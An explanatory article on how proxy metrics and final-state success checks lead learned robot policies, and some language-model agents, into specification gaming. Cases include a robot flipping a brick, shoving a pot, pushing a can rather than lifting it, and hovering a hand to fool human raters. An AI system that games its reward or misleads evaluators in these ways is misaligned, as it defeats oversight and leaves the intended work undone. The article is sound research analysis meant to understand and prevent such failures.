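# Objective misspecification and proxy metrics as sources of long-horizon failures in learned robot policies

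## What does a robot policy's score measure, and what does it leave out?

In robot learning, objective misspecification is a mismatch between the objective engineers use to train or select a policy and what they want the robot to do. A policy is the robot's control program, a learned function that maps what the robot observes, and usually an instruction, to its next actions. Engineers need a score to tell a good policy from a bad one, but the scores that are easiest to compute mostly measure where objects end up and contain little information about how they got there.

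### How engineers train a policy

Many general-purpose policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA model extends a vision-language model, a neural network already trained on large collections of images and text, to output robot actions. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, reserve the term for systems that generate control commands directly from images and an instruction, which excludes systems that only choose from ready-made skills. π0.6, a recent VLA model described in *RL Token* (2026), takes up to four camera images, an instruction and readings of the robot's own posture, and outputs 50 actions at a time, enough for one second of movement.

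A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the initial scene to success, failure or time-out. If π0.6 carried out every batch of actions in full, a one-minute rollout would contain 3,000 actions. A long-horizon task consists of several dependent subtasks, so an early error can surface much later. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) splits the instruction to store a bottle of water in the fridge into four subtasks: open the fridge, pick up the bottle, place it inside, and close the fridge. A poor grip on the bottle may do no harm until the arm reaches the shelf.

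Behaviour cloning, one of the two main ways to train a policy, teaches it to reproduce the actions recorded in demonstrations, which people usually supply by steering the robot remotely. Training raises the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action in each recorded situation. The demonstrator's actions take the place of an explicit definition of good behaviour, so nobody has to design a reward, which *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) counts as an advantage.

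Reinforcement learning does need such a statement. The policy acts, a reward function assigns a number r to each step, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over the rollouts that policy π produces, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward can be very sparse. In *RL Token*, a human supervisor labels the end of each episode, and the policy receives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, lists sparse and delayed rewards among the persistent difficulties of reinforcement learning because they make it hard to tell which actions caused the result.

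Engineers often use the two methods in sequence. General-purpose policies learn from demonstrations and then typically need adaptation before they perform well enough to deploy, as Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*. When Kawaharazuka and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2025, most reinforcement learning on VLA models still ran in simulation or in simplified physical set-ups. Korniak and colleagues later improved a general policy on many tasks at once, and it also got better at tasks it had not practised.

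In filtered fine-tuning, the robot attempts the tasks, engineers discard every rollout whose return falls below a threshold, and the policy imitates the rest. The update is plain imitation, but a success score determines which rollouts the policy imitates, so a careless rollout that passes the threshold counts as much as a careful one.

### The objective, the test and the intention

The training objective is the quantity that the learning algorithm improves, either the probability of the demonstrated actions or the expected return. The success predicate is the test, usually on the final state, that determines whether a rollout counts as a success. Designers want something different from both, and nobody writes most of it down. The objective and predicate coincide when engineers use the predicate as the reward. They differ in pure behaviour cloning, where the policy never trains on the predicate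 and developers use it only to compare finished policies and keep the one with the highest success rate.

Success predicates tend to be short. One task in LIBERO, a widely used simulation benchmark, is to put a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and close the drawer. Valle and colleagues show that the test for this task checks only that the drawer is closed and the bowl is in it. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) gives a more general form, a list of distances that must all be within their tolerances at the same time. A cube, for example, must be within 4 centimetres of its target. That evaluation counts a rollout as a success if any state along the way passes, even if the cube later slides off target.

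Developers have good reasons to keep the tests this short. They write each task's test by hand, using functions the simulator already provides, such as checks for whether two objects touch or whether one is inside another. Valle and colleagues point out that writing step-by-step tests for a benchmark of dozens or hundreds of tasks would take a lot of expert labour.

A pass-or-fail score hides differences among failures and among successes. A robot that cannot open the fridge, one that drops the bottle on the way and one that tries to put the bottle in before opening the door all receive the same "fail". In many rollouts scored as successes in earlier experiments by the same researchers, the robot dropped the object outside the cabinet, next to the door, and then pushed it inside by closing the door.

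A predicate like this is a proxy metric, a measurable score that people use in place of what they want. If they train or select a policy on it and it departs from what they want, the objective is misspecified, even if no policy has yet exploited the mismatch. Specification gaming, by contrast, is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming*. They attribute it to how people specified the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm, and they count the training environment as part of the specification along with the reward.

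When the objective is a reward, researchers use the term reward hacking, as does *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, which lists overlooked side effects among the dangers of optimising a proxy. The object that the cabinet door swept inside is a borderline case because it ended up where the designers wanted it. Whether the robot gamed the test depends on whether the intended outcome includes how the object got there.

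### A coffee can with a bottle on top

In one example from *SafeStage*, a benchmark of simulated manipulation risks (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a bottle rests on a coffee can, and the instruction is to move the can onto a plate. When the policy moves the can, the bottle falls, but a conventional checker still records a success because the can reaches the plate. Luo and colleagues call this an unsafe success, meaning a rollout that meets the success predicate but violates a safety requirement. A careful robot would also get the can onto the plate, but it would lift the bottle down first, which takes more actions in a particular order.

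A procedural requirement is a condition on how a robot does a task, not only on how the task ends. It might specify an order of steps or a state to avoid. A prerequisite is a procedural requirement that must be met before a given step may begin. Here, the bottle must be off the can before the can moves.

Luo and colleagues make this precise by comparing two moments in the rollout. The robot commits when moving the can could first break the support. Reaching for the can or gripping it does not count unless that already unsettles the bottle. The hazard ends when the bottle is safe. If the robot commits before the hazard ends, it has violated the prerequisite.

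Safe state progression is a stricter requirement, under which the robot may pass only through states that cause no harm and from which it can still complete the task. Suppose the robot sweeps the bottle off the can with its arm, and the bottle knocks the plate to the floor, out of reach. The prerequisite is now met because nothing rests on the can, but the task has become impossible.

Adding a condition to the checker, such as requiring the bottle to stand upright at the end, would catch this fall. It would not help in the case of the object behind the cabinet door, because that rollout ended in the state the instruction called for. A test on the final state gives the same result for every rollout that ends in that state, so it cannot fully check the order of earlier events. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) lists other violations that a binary success can hide: excessive contact, disturbed bystander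 objects, an unstable grip and collisions of the robot with itself.

The robot did follow its instruction, which never mentions the bottle, but the designers still did not want the bottle on the floor. The instruction and the checker both omit this requirement, which most people would understand without being told.

### A claim about proxies in general

In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) link many safety failures in long-horizon tasks to mismatched specifications. They argue that a policy may optimise proxy metrics that are easy to score and give too little weight to satisfying prerequisites and keeping the state safe as the task progresses.

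By safety they mean a good deal more than the absence of collisions. They distinguish four kinds, and the coffee can illustrates each:

| Kind of safety | What it concerns | With the coffee can |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Harm to people, the robot, objects or surroundings | The bottle breaks |
| Procedural | Task order, preconditions, constraints and recoverable states | The can moves while the bottle still rests on it |
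| Operational | States in which the robot should no longer carry on by itself | The arm keeps working among the broken glass |
| Semantic | Hazardous instructions, misread goals, omitted constraints | Nobody mentioned the bottle |

Kim and colleagues describe the four kinds as orthogonal, though one careless movement of the can may violate all of them. Their claim about proxies mainly concerns procedural safety, where testing the final state is also least useful.

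Kim and colleagues give no figure or citation for their claim that this problem explains many failures. For their literature review, they searched databases such as IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar, followed up references, and chose papers up to April 2026 for their relevance to safety in long-horizon manipulation. Papers chosen this way can show that the problem occurs, but not what share of failures it explains, so they can't establish that it explains many.

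The survey also describes other ways a robot can skip a prerequisite. A planner may put the subtasks in the wrong order, the robot may misread the scene, or execution may drift from what the plan assumed. None of these requires a faulty objective, so the fallen bottle alone is not enough to identify the cause. A policy might move the can too early because its training rewarded only moving the can, or because it never learned to recognise that one object supports another.

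### Why manipulation is the usual test case

Much of this research concerns manipulation, in which a robot handles objects, usually with an arm and a gripper. Kim and colleagues compare manipulation with navigation and legged locomotion on five factors: long-horizon dependence, tasks specified by meaning, physical contact, unsafe behaviour in runs that nominally succeed, and coupling between planning, policy and execution. They judge all five central to manipulation, but only long-horizon dependence central to navigation and only contact central to locomotion. They base these qualitative judgements on representative papers.

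Subtasks in manipulation depend on each other through the objects they involve. An early planning error can have no effect until the robot handles the affected object, which may be many steps later. Contact also makes some errors permanent. As Kim and colleagues note, a brief overload can irreversibly jam an insertion or damage an object. By contrast, a mobile robot that takes a wrong turn in an empty corridor can usually drive back.

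A robot has to touch things to do its work, so developers cannot use a simple count of collisions as a safety score. In the benchmark by Luo and colleagues, the gripper must touch the object named in the instruction, but if that object brushes against a fragile object nearby, the contact may count as a violation. Test designers therefore have to specify, for each task, which objects may touch and how.

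## Why does maximising an easy score lead to skipped steps?

In the coffee-can task of Luo and colleagues, a reward that depends only on the final state is the same whether the robot lifts the bottle down first or lets it fall. The choice between the two routes therefore depends on whatever else affects the expected return. Discounting, time limits and the risk of failing an extra subtask all favour the shorter route, which skips the step of lifting the bottle down.

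### Two routes to the same plate

Suppose the direct route takes 20 steps and always succeeds. The safe route takes 35 steps because the robot must also pick up the bottle and set it down on the table. Each of these two subtasks succeeds 90% of the time, and a failure in either ends the rollout with no reward, so the safe route succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of attempts. The robot earns a reward of 1 when the can reaches the plate, and each step of delay multiplies that reward by a discount factor of 0.99.

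| Route | Steps | Chance of success | Value with discounting | Value without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, bottle falls | 20 | 100% | 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 | 1 |
| Safe, bottle moved first | 35 | 81% | 0.81 × 0.99³⁵ ≈ 0.57 | 0.81 |

A policy that maximises expected return lets the bottle fall. To reverse that, the penalty for a violation would have to exceed about 0.25, measured from the start of the rollout. If the penalty comes on the last step, it is discounted too, so it would have to exceed about 0.30.

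Without discounting, the direct route still scores higher, 1 to 0.81, because the safe route's extra subtasks can fail. Better skill narrows this gap, but even a perfectly reliable robot would only score the same on both routes. A time limit can reduce the safe route's score more than either discounting or the risk of failure. If rollouts end after 30 steps, the safe route scores zero, however skilled the robot is.

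The final reward discourages skipping a prerequisite only to the extent that skipping it makes the desired final state less likely. A robot can't put a bottle into a closed fridge, so a policy that skips opening the door gets no reward. If a falling bottle only sometimes knocks the plate away, then with discounting, the safe route scores higher than the direct route only when the direct route succeeds less than about 70% of the time.

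Long tasks make the problem worse because each added precaution can itself fail. A robot that takes six precautions, each 90% reliable, finishes only 53% of its attempts. If none of the six affects the final state, a robot that skips them all loses no score.

### How training breaks the tie

Discounting can make physical robots work faster. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains robot arms to insert memory cards, assemble shelves and fit timing belts. The policy gets a reward only when a classifier detects from camera images that the task is complete. The trained policies took 5.4 seconds per attempt on average, compared with 9.6 seconds for policies that learned by imitation. The developers attribute this speed to the discount factor, which makes a reward worth more the sooner the policy collects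 it.

The developers wanted speed, and the policies reached a 100% success rate on every task, so this is not a case of misspecification. But the same pressure for speed acts on any step the reward ignores. In grasping tasks, the developers also added a small penalty for gripper actions to discourage needless ones. Lifting a bottle off a can would take at least two extra gripper actions, and each would incur the penalty.

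Other systems reward success without any discount. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the average success rate as its objective. To maximise it, the researchers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This algorithm runs several rollouts of the same instruction and gives each an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely, and the others less likely.

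A group of eight rollouts of the coffee-can task might include three that use the direct route and succeed, and five that use the safe route, one of which fails because the robot drops the bottle. The average reward is 0.875, so each success gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the failure gets about −2.65. The direct rollouts average +0.38 and the safe ones −0.23. Training on this group pushes the policy towards the direct route, even though four of the five safe attempts earned the same reward as the direct ones. If all eight had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

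*PolicyTrim* (2026) treats this last case as a defect, since a policy with a high success rate stops improving and has no incentive to finish sooner. It adds a reward for saving steps, which makes robots more efficient but also brings back the time pressure that an undiscounted reward lacks. *VLA-RL* (2025) reports that episodes became shorter as training succeeded and takes this as a sign of more efficient movement, but episode length alone can't show whether a robot took a smoother path or skipped a step.

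In one simulated task in *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), a robot has to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the arm grasped the can, carried it and put it down. After reinforcement learning with a reward only for success, the policy pushed the can along the table instead. *SimpleVLA-RL* explains that grasping and pushing earn equal rewards when they succeed.

Equal rewards alone would not displace the grasp, so something else probably favoured the push, most likely its reliability. The policy that had only imitated 1,000 demonstrations completed this task 28.1% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised that to 61.2%. Limiting the number of steps and removing the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting policy may also have favoured the push. The researchers welcomed it as an efficient new solution, which it is on a clear table, but the same reward would also favour pushing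 an open, full can, which could spill.

### A reward, a filter and a yardstick

A score can also shape a policy that never receives it as a reward, if the score is used to filter the training data. *SITCOM* (2025) collected demonstrations for a simulator that had none by running an existing model and using simple rules to pick out the successful rollouts. People then filtered the results, which left 100 trajectories for training.

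Suppose a policy takes the direct route and the safe route equally often, and a filter selects rollouts for training without human checks. Of every 100 rollouts, all 50 direct ones pass the filter but only about 40 of the 50 safe ones do, so the safe route's share drops from 50% of the rollouts to 45% of the training data. If the new policy copies that mixture, its skill stays the same and the developers repeat the process, the safe route's share falls to 26% after five rounds and 11% after ten, even though no one has rewarded the robot for knocking over a bottle.

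Success filters can also make a policy safer. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark of safety rules that apply over the course of a rollout, measures violations as a share of the situations in which a rule applied. Failed rollouts broke rules 1.7 to 7 times as often as successful ones, so discarding failures removes a lot of unsafe behaviour. Successful rollouts still broke a rule in 0.7% to 4.1% of those situations, depending on the policy and benchmark. A success filter may therefore improve safety on average but still remove careful behaviour in tasks where care makes success less likely.

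Developers also use scores to choose between methods or between checkpoints, the copies of a policy saved during training. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), another safety benchmark, two fine-tuned VLA models, π0 and π0.5, succeeded in 32.0% and 31.8% of rollouts, with violation rates of 23.8% and 17.5%. A developer who looked only at success would pick π0 for a 0.2-point advantage and accept a violation rate 6.3 points higher.

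The choice of score also affects which methods other researchers adopt. *SimpleVLA-RL* ranks methods by success rate, and HIL-SERL uses success rate and completion time. A method that taught the robot to move the bottle first would look worse on both measures.

Choosing a checkpoint can't create new behaviour, so it is a weaker form of optimisation than training on a reward. Its effect depends on the candidates. For example, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) showed software-writing agents one set of tests and hid a second set, which combined features that the visible tests checked one at a time. Always keeping the version with the best visible score produced the largest gap between scores on the two sets for one agent, Codex, but not for another, OpenCode.

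### Goodhart's law and hackable proxies

The problem is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to compression. An evaluator reduces a rich objective to a single score, so it gives the same score to behaviours that differ in ways people care about. The paper's example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument that earn the same mark. The two routes to the plate are a physical example of the same problem.

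*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that optimisation can cause a very large loss in something the proxy omits for a very small gain in the proxy. If the two extra subtasks each succeed 99.9% of the time and there is no discounting, skipping them gains only 0.002, but a perfect optimiser would still knock over the bottle in every rollout. In real training, noise would probably hide a difference that small.

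Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a 2022 paper that also circulates under the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise at all. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the wrong order:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is the expected return under each reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. In the coffee-can task, π is the safe route and π′ the direct one, if the true reward penalises the fallen bottle heavily enough.

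A cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen illustrates the definition. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it.

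The result changes when a robot's behaviour involves chance. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times out of ten. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom gives the first robot the higher average score, 1 against 0.9, even though the owner, who also counts the kitchen, would give the first robot 1 and the second 1.9.

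This is an instance of a general theorem. If the set of policies includes every stochastic policy (every way of choosing actions with some probability), a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same return, which makes it useless, or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each state-action pair. Each weight is how often the policy visits that pair, with later visits counting for less. Small changes to a stochastic policy can shift these frequencies in many directions. Unless the two rewards rank all these changes the same way, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. This problem remains even among policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or among those that act almost deterministically.

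Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of policies has a useful proxy that differs from the true reward and is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a minor oversight in this theorem, which fails when the policies' visit frequencies all lie on a single line. It also extends the theory to policies that train in a learned simulation of the world, where errors in the simulation can reverse the ranking of two policies even when the reward is right. The guarantee for finite sets no longer holds in this setting.

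The theorem applies to a choice between ten checkpoints because the set is finite, but it shows only that a safe score exists, not that success rate is one. Success rate ranks the two models in *MANIGUARD* in the wrong order if the penalty for a violation is more than about a thirtieth of the value of a success.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of a hackable proxy "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable whether the proxy overrates bad behaviour or underrates very good behaviour, even though training is unlikely to find behaviour that scores badly. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their theorem covers rewards that depend on the current state and action, whereas a rule about the order of steps can also depend on history.

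*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to how engineers choose rewards. The definition starts from a base policy, such as one that imitates people. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising this proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

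Suppose the demonstrators always move the bottle first. No bottle ever falls, so success and the true reward agree on their behaviour. The designers have no evidence that the success score is flawed until training leads the policy away from what the demonstrators did. Without discounting, the careful base policy earns 0.81, and the direct route earns 1 minus the penalty for the fallen bottle. By this definition, the direct route is reward hacking if that penalty exceeds 0.19.

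### Does a more capable policy exploit its score more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated environments: motorway traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They built nine flawed proxies and trained policies on them. They mainly varied model size, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some environments they also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations.

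The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell abruptly. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small models let their cars merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, models stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the motorway then sped up, which raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. An engineer who looked only at the smaller models would not have predicted this.

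The other measures of capability mostly showed the same pattern. In the traffic simulation, more precise actions left the proxy roughly constant and lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both the proxy and the true reward, then lowered the true reward. The proxies were plausible, since most correlated positively with the true reward. Pan and colleagues also distinguish proxies that give the right goals the wrong weights, proxies that measure a different quantity, and proxies that measure the right quantity in too narrow a range of places or times. A test on the final state resembles the last kind, because it checks the scene at only one moment.

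Results from 2026 on language models are mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of specification gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier level. More reasoning effort at inference also raised the rate, but less strongly. However, Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests in stronger models. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that larger models hacked less, although the largest model's rate was still 11.9% under the most favourable conditions.

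The two-route example is consistent with both findings. A more skilled policy completes the extra subtasks more reliably, so taking the careful route lowers its expected score by less. Training on the score makes the policy better at finding any advantage the shortcut still has. Either change can make a model more capable, but the first reduces gaming and the second increases it.

Harder tasks should then lead to more gaming, because they make the intended route less reliable. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave language models puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi along with opportunities to cheat, and found that cheating rose with difficulty for most models and puzzles. In *SpecBench*, the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. That figure is harder to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues count any gap as reward hacking, even when the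 agent simply lacks the skill to make the parts of a large program work together.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. Under certain conditions, an agent with limited capabilities can use the same proxy to improve on the status quo. This result agrees with the advice of Skalse and colleagues to limit either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation, but it does not establish where a robotics engineer should set the limit.

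Evidence from robots is more limited. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a learned visual reward increased both successes and actions on the wrong object, while training on true task completion increased only successes. In the *SafeStage* tests, the two policies that completed more tasks also left more unsafe final states. But those policies differ in many ways besides capability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of capability, which Pan and colleagues were able to do by changing the size of one model.

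A weak robot policy may also cause little harm because it hardly does anything. In *MANIGUARD*, fine-tuning on demonstrations with safety annotations raised the violation rate of SmolVLA, a small VLA model, from 16.8% to 37.3%, but the rate fell among rollouts in which the robot engaged with the task.

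## What have robots been observed doing instead of the intended task?

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming from existing lists and from other researchers' contributions. In some of the robot cases, the reward omitted a required step. In others, a human rater could not see what the robot was really doing, or the simulator's physics had an error that helped the policy.

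### A brick turned upside down

In one of the best-known cases, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. Rewarding only the finished stack taught the arm nothing, because random movements almost never stack two bricks, so the researchers added smaller rewards for partial progress. In the published version, the arm earns 0.125 per step when its fingers are close to the first brick, 0.25 when that brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when the bricks are stacked.

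In an earlier version, as Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the reward was the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. The arm flipped the brick over, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward without any stacking. They point out that a fuller reward would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Popov and colleagues mention the flip only briefly and call the reward a grasping reward, but in both accounts the arm was rewarded for the brick's height without lifting it.

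In another early version, the arm picked up the brick and never stacked it. Letting go would have ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began. This is less clearly gaming. The published reward gives at most 0.5 per step for a held brick and 1 for a stacked brick, so stacking yields more reward over a whole attempt. If the early values were similar, the reward favoured stacking and the arm had failed to learn it. Krakovna's post introducing her list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, restricts the term to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

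Popov and colleagues found these faults while designing the reward, and the policy they eventually trained stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 attempts.

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a famous example from outside robotics, the designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly but also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. The boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Rewards for progress can create this kind of loop. Checking the final state would be enough to detect both this failure and the flipped brick, because the race is unfinished and the bricks are not stacked, but not to detect a robot that reaches the goal by an unintended method.

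### A can pushed instead of lifted

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, a robot successfully moved a can to a pot by pushing it, although every demonstration had shown the can being lifted. The researchers call this behaviour "pushcut", for a push-driven shortcut. They saw it again in tasks where the robot had to place one object to the left or right of another. Their reward depends only on success, so the robot can earn it without grasping or lifting anything. They also encouraged the policy to explore, for example by raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.6, which makes its actions more random.

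The paper presents the robot's pushing the can instead of lifting it as a discovery, and compares it to the "aha moment" of the language model DeepSeek-R1, which also emerged during reinforcement learning. In this view, the demonstrations showed one way to move a can, and the robot found a quicker one during training. A less favourable interpretation is that lifting the can was part of the task, and the robot skipped it because the score depended only on where the can ended up.

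Which reading is right depends on what the instruction asks for, what the push disturbs, and whether it works outside the simulator. *Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same task and provides some of the evidence needed to decide. It states that the instruction requires the arm to lift the can and place it beside the pot, while the success checker tests only the final positions. If so, the push violates the instruction, however well it works. A designer who mentioned lifting only because it is the usual way to move a can might still be happy with the result.

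Deng and colleagues also found a cruder shortcut, in which the can stays still and the arm shoves the pot towards it. They call this a "shove-cheat" and define it as a successful rollout that moves the pot by at least 10 centimetres. They compared three training methods, with five training runs each:

- Binary GRPO uses the same pass-or-fail reward and settings as *SimpleVLA-RL*.
- RL-ZVP also learns from groups of rollouts that all succeed or all fail, using the policy's own uncertainty as the signal.
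- Prism-GRPO adds a quality score q between 0 and 1, so that reward = success + 0.2q. The score is higher when the strongest force on any object other than the target is lower.

Because the quality score adds at most 0.2, every success in Prism-GRPO still gets a higher reward than every failure. The researchers then tested each method 25 times on a real robot.

| Method | Shove rate in simulation (range over five runs) | Shoves on the real robot | Clean successes on the real robot |
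|---|---|---|---|
| Binary GRPO | 0.7–7.0% | 1 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| RL-ZVP | 0.6–20.0% | 5 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Prism-GRPO | 0.6–1.3% | 0 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

The five RL-ZVP runs used the same method and flawed checker, yet their shove rates ranged from under 1% to 20%, so a single training run can't show whether a checker is safe to train on. The real-robot results are weaker evidence because, with 25 trials per method, chance could easily explain the difference between one shove and none, or between four clean successes and six.

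The shove is plainly gaming. It ignores the instruction and displaces the pot, and it often fails on the real robot, where the pot moves a much shorter distance. There is less evidence on pushing the can. *SimpleVLA-RL* tested four other tasks on real robots, so it doesn't show whether the push works outside simulation. The measures used by Deng and colleagues would not resolve the question either, because a robot that gently slid the can up to the pot would probably pass both. Their quality score concerns force on objects other than the target, and their shove rate counts only rollouts in which the pot moves.

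A better test would make pushing harmful, for instance by filling an open can or putting a glass in the can's path. If the robot went back to lifting, training would have added pushing as a second method. If it kept pushing, training would have replaced careful lifting with a method that works only on a clear table.

Designers who care about the grasp can also reward it. One reward in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), used to train the VLA model π0.5, gives 0.2 when the robot grasps the object and 1 when it places it. Under that reward, a successful push would earn 1, and successfully lifting and placing the can would earn 1.2. If the robot lifted and placed the can 80% of the time, and otherwise failed before the grasp, it would earn 0.96 on average, so pushing would earn more only if it succeeded more than 96% of the time. In another *Beyond Imitation* task, pushing is the intended behavior, because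 the robot has to push a cube into a marked area.

### A hand in front of the camera

Some designers avoid writing a reward by hand and learn one from people's judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network then learned a reward that predicted their choices:

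P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Here R(A) is the total predicted reward over clip A. The policy was trained to maximise this predicted reward while people continued to compare new clips.

OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot tasked with grasping an object. The robot instead held its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The raters could not judge depth well enough to tell whether the hand was touching the object, so the learned reward favoured something that looked like a grasp from one angle. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

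Training reinforced whatever the raters preferred, and from their viewing angle a hovering hand looked like success. OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators, but the robot didn't need to intend to mislead anyone. Reward models that score camera images can make similar errors, such as rewarding a robot for handling the wrong object.

A learned reward can be wrong even when it is trained on correct comparisons. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. An agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The comparisons were correct because a program with access to the true score made them in place of human raters. But the reward network was trained only on early play, and it captured only part of what counts as playing well. More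 comparisons during training can correct this error, but they would not have helped with the hovering hand unless the raters also got a better view.

### Physics that exists only in the simulator

In one example from Krakovna and colleagues, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The designers had assumed that, under the simulated physics, the robot would have to walk to move forward. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases matter outside simulation too, because designers of real systems also make assumptions without realizing it.

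Grasping policies can exploit simulators in a similar way. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports that policies for many-fingered robot hands trained in simulation often rely on unrealistic friction and then fail on real hardware. The reward does not require the grip to hold under real friction. In the paper, the hand catches objects instead of picking them up from a table. This avoids contacts before the grasp, which a policy could exploit, and encourages grips that wrap around the object.

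The problem also affects objects with joints, such as doors and drawers. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) trained policies with a reward based on how far a joint had moved. Some policies succeeded by exploiting simulator quirks, even though the objects moved in physically implausible ways. A high success rate in simulation therefore doesn't mean that a simulated drawer behaves like a real one.

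Some engineers replace the hand-built simulator with a neural network trained to predict what will happen next. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested such networks for ANYmal D, a four-legged walking robot. The training data contained 10,000 recorded moments and no falls. In the single-network simulators, the trained policies fell in at most one of 512 episodes, but they fell in all 80 physics-based test episodes. The policies had moved into situations far from the training data, where the networks' errors made the policies look stable. A learned simulator for manipulation might have the same gap if its training data included no dropped glasses.

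Shoving the pot also worked partly because the simulator's physics were inaccurate. Deng and colleagues explain that the robot should use its right arm when the can is to the right of the pot and its left arm when the can is to the left. In some scenes with the can on the left, the policy reused the right-arm movement and hit the pot. The simulator sent the pot unrealistically far, and the checker, which ignored whether the pot had moved, recorded a success. More accurate physics would have removed much of the reward for shoving the pot, even with the same checker. It would probably have discouraged pushing the can less, since cans also slide on real tables.

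### Short tasks and uncounted cases

Most of these tasks are short, so they end before a skipped requirement can affect later work. The Lego task ends after 7.5 seconds, and moving the can to the pot takes 150 to 230 steps. If the robot next had to put something in the pot, a pot 10 centimetres out of place might ruin that step, but the success test covers only moving the can.

One failure in the experiments of Popov and colleagues comes closer to a long-horizon failure. Rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to grip the brick in a way that was unsuitable for stacking. The grip satisfied the grasping reward, and the problem appeared only at the next subtask. The reward for the first subtask omitted a prerequisite of the second, which can also happen in much longer tasks.

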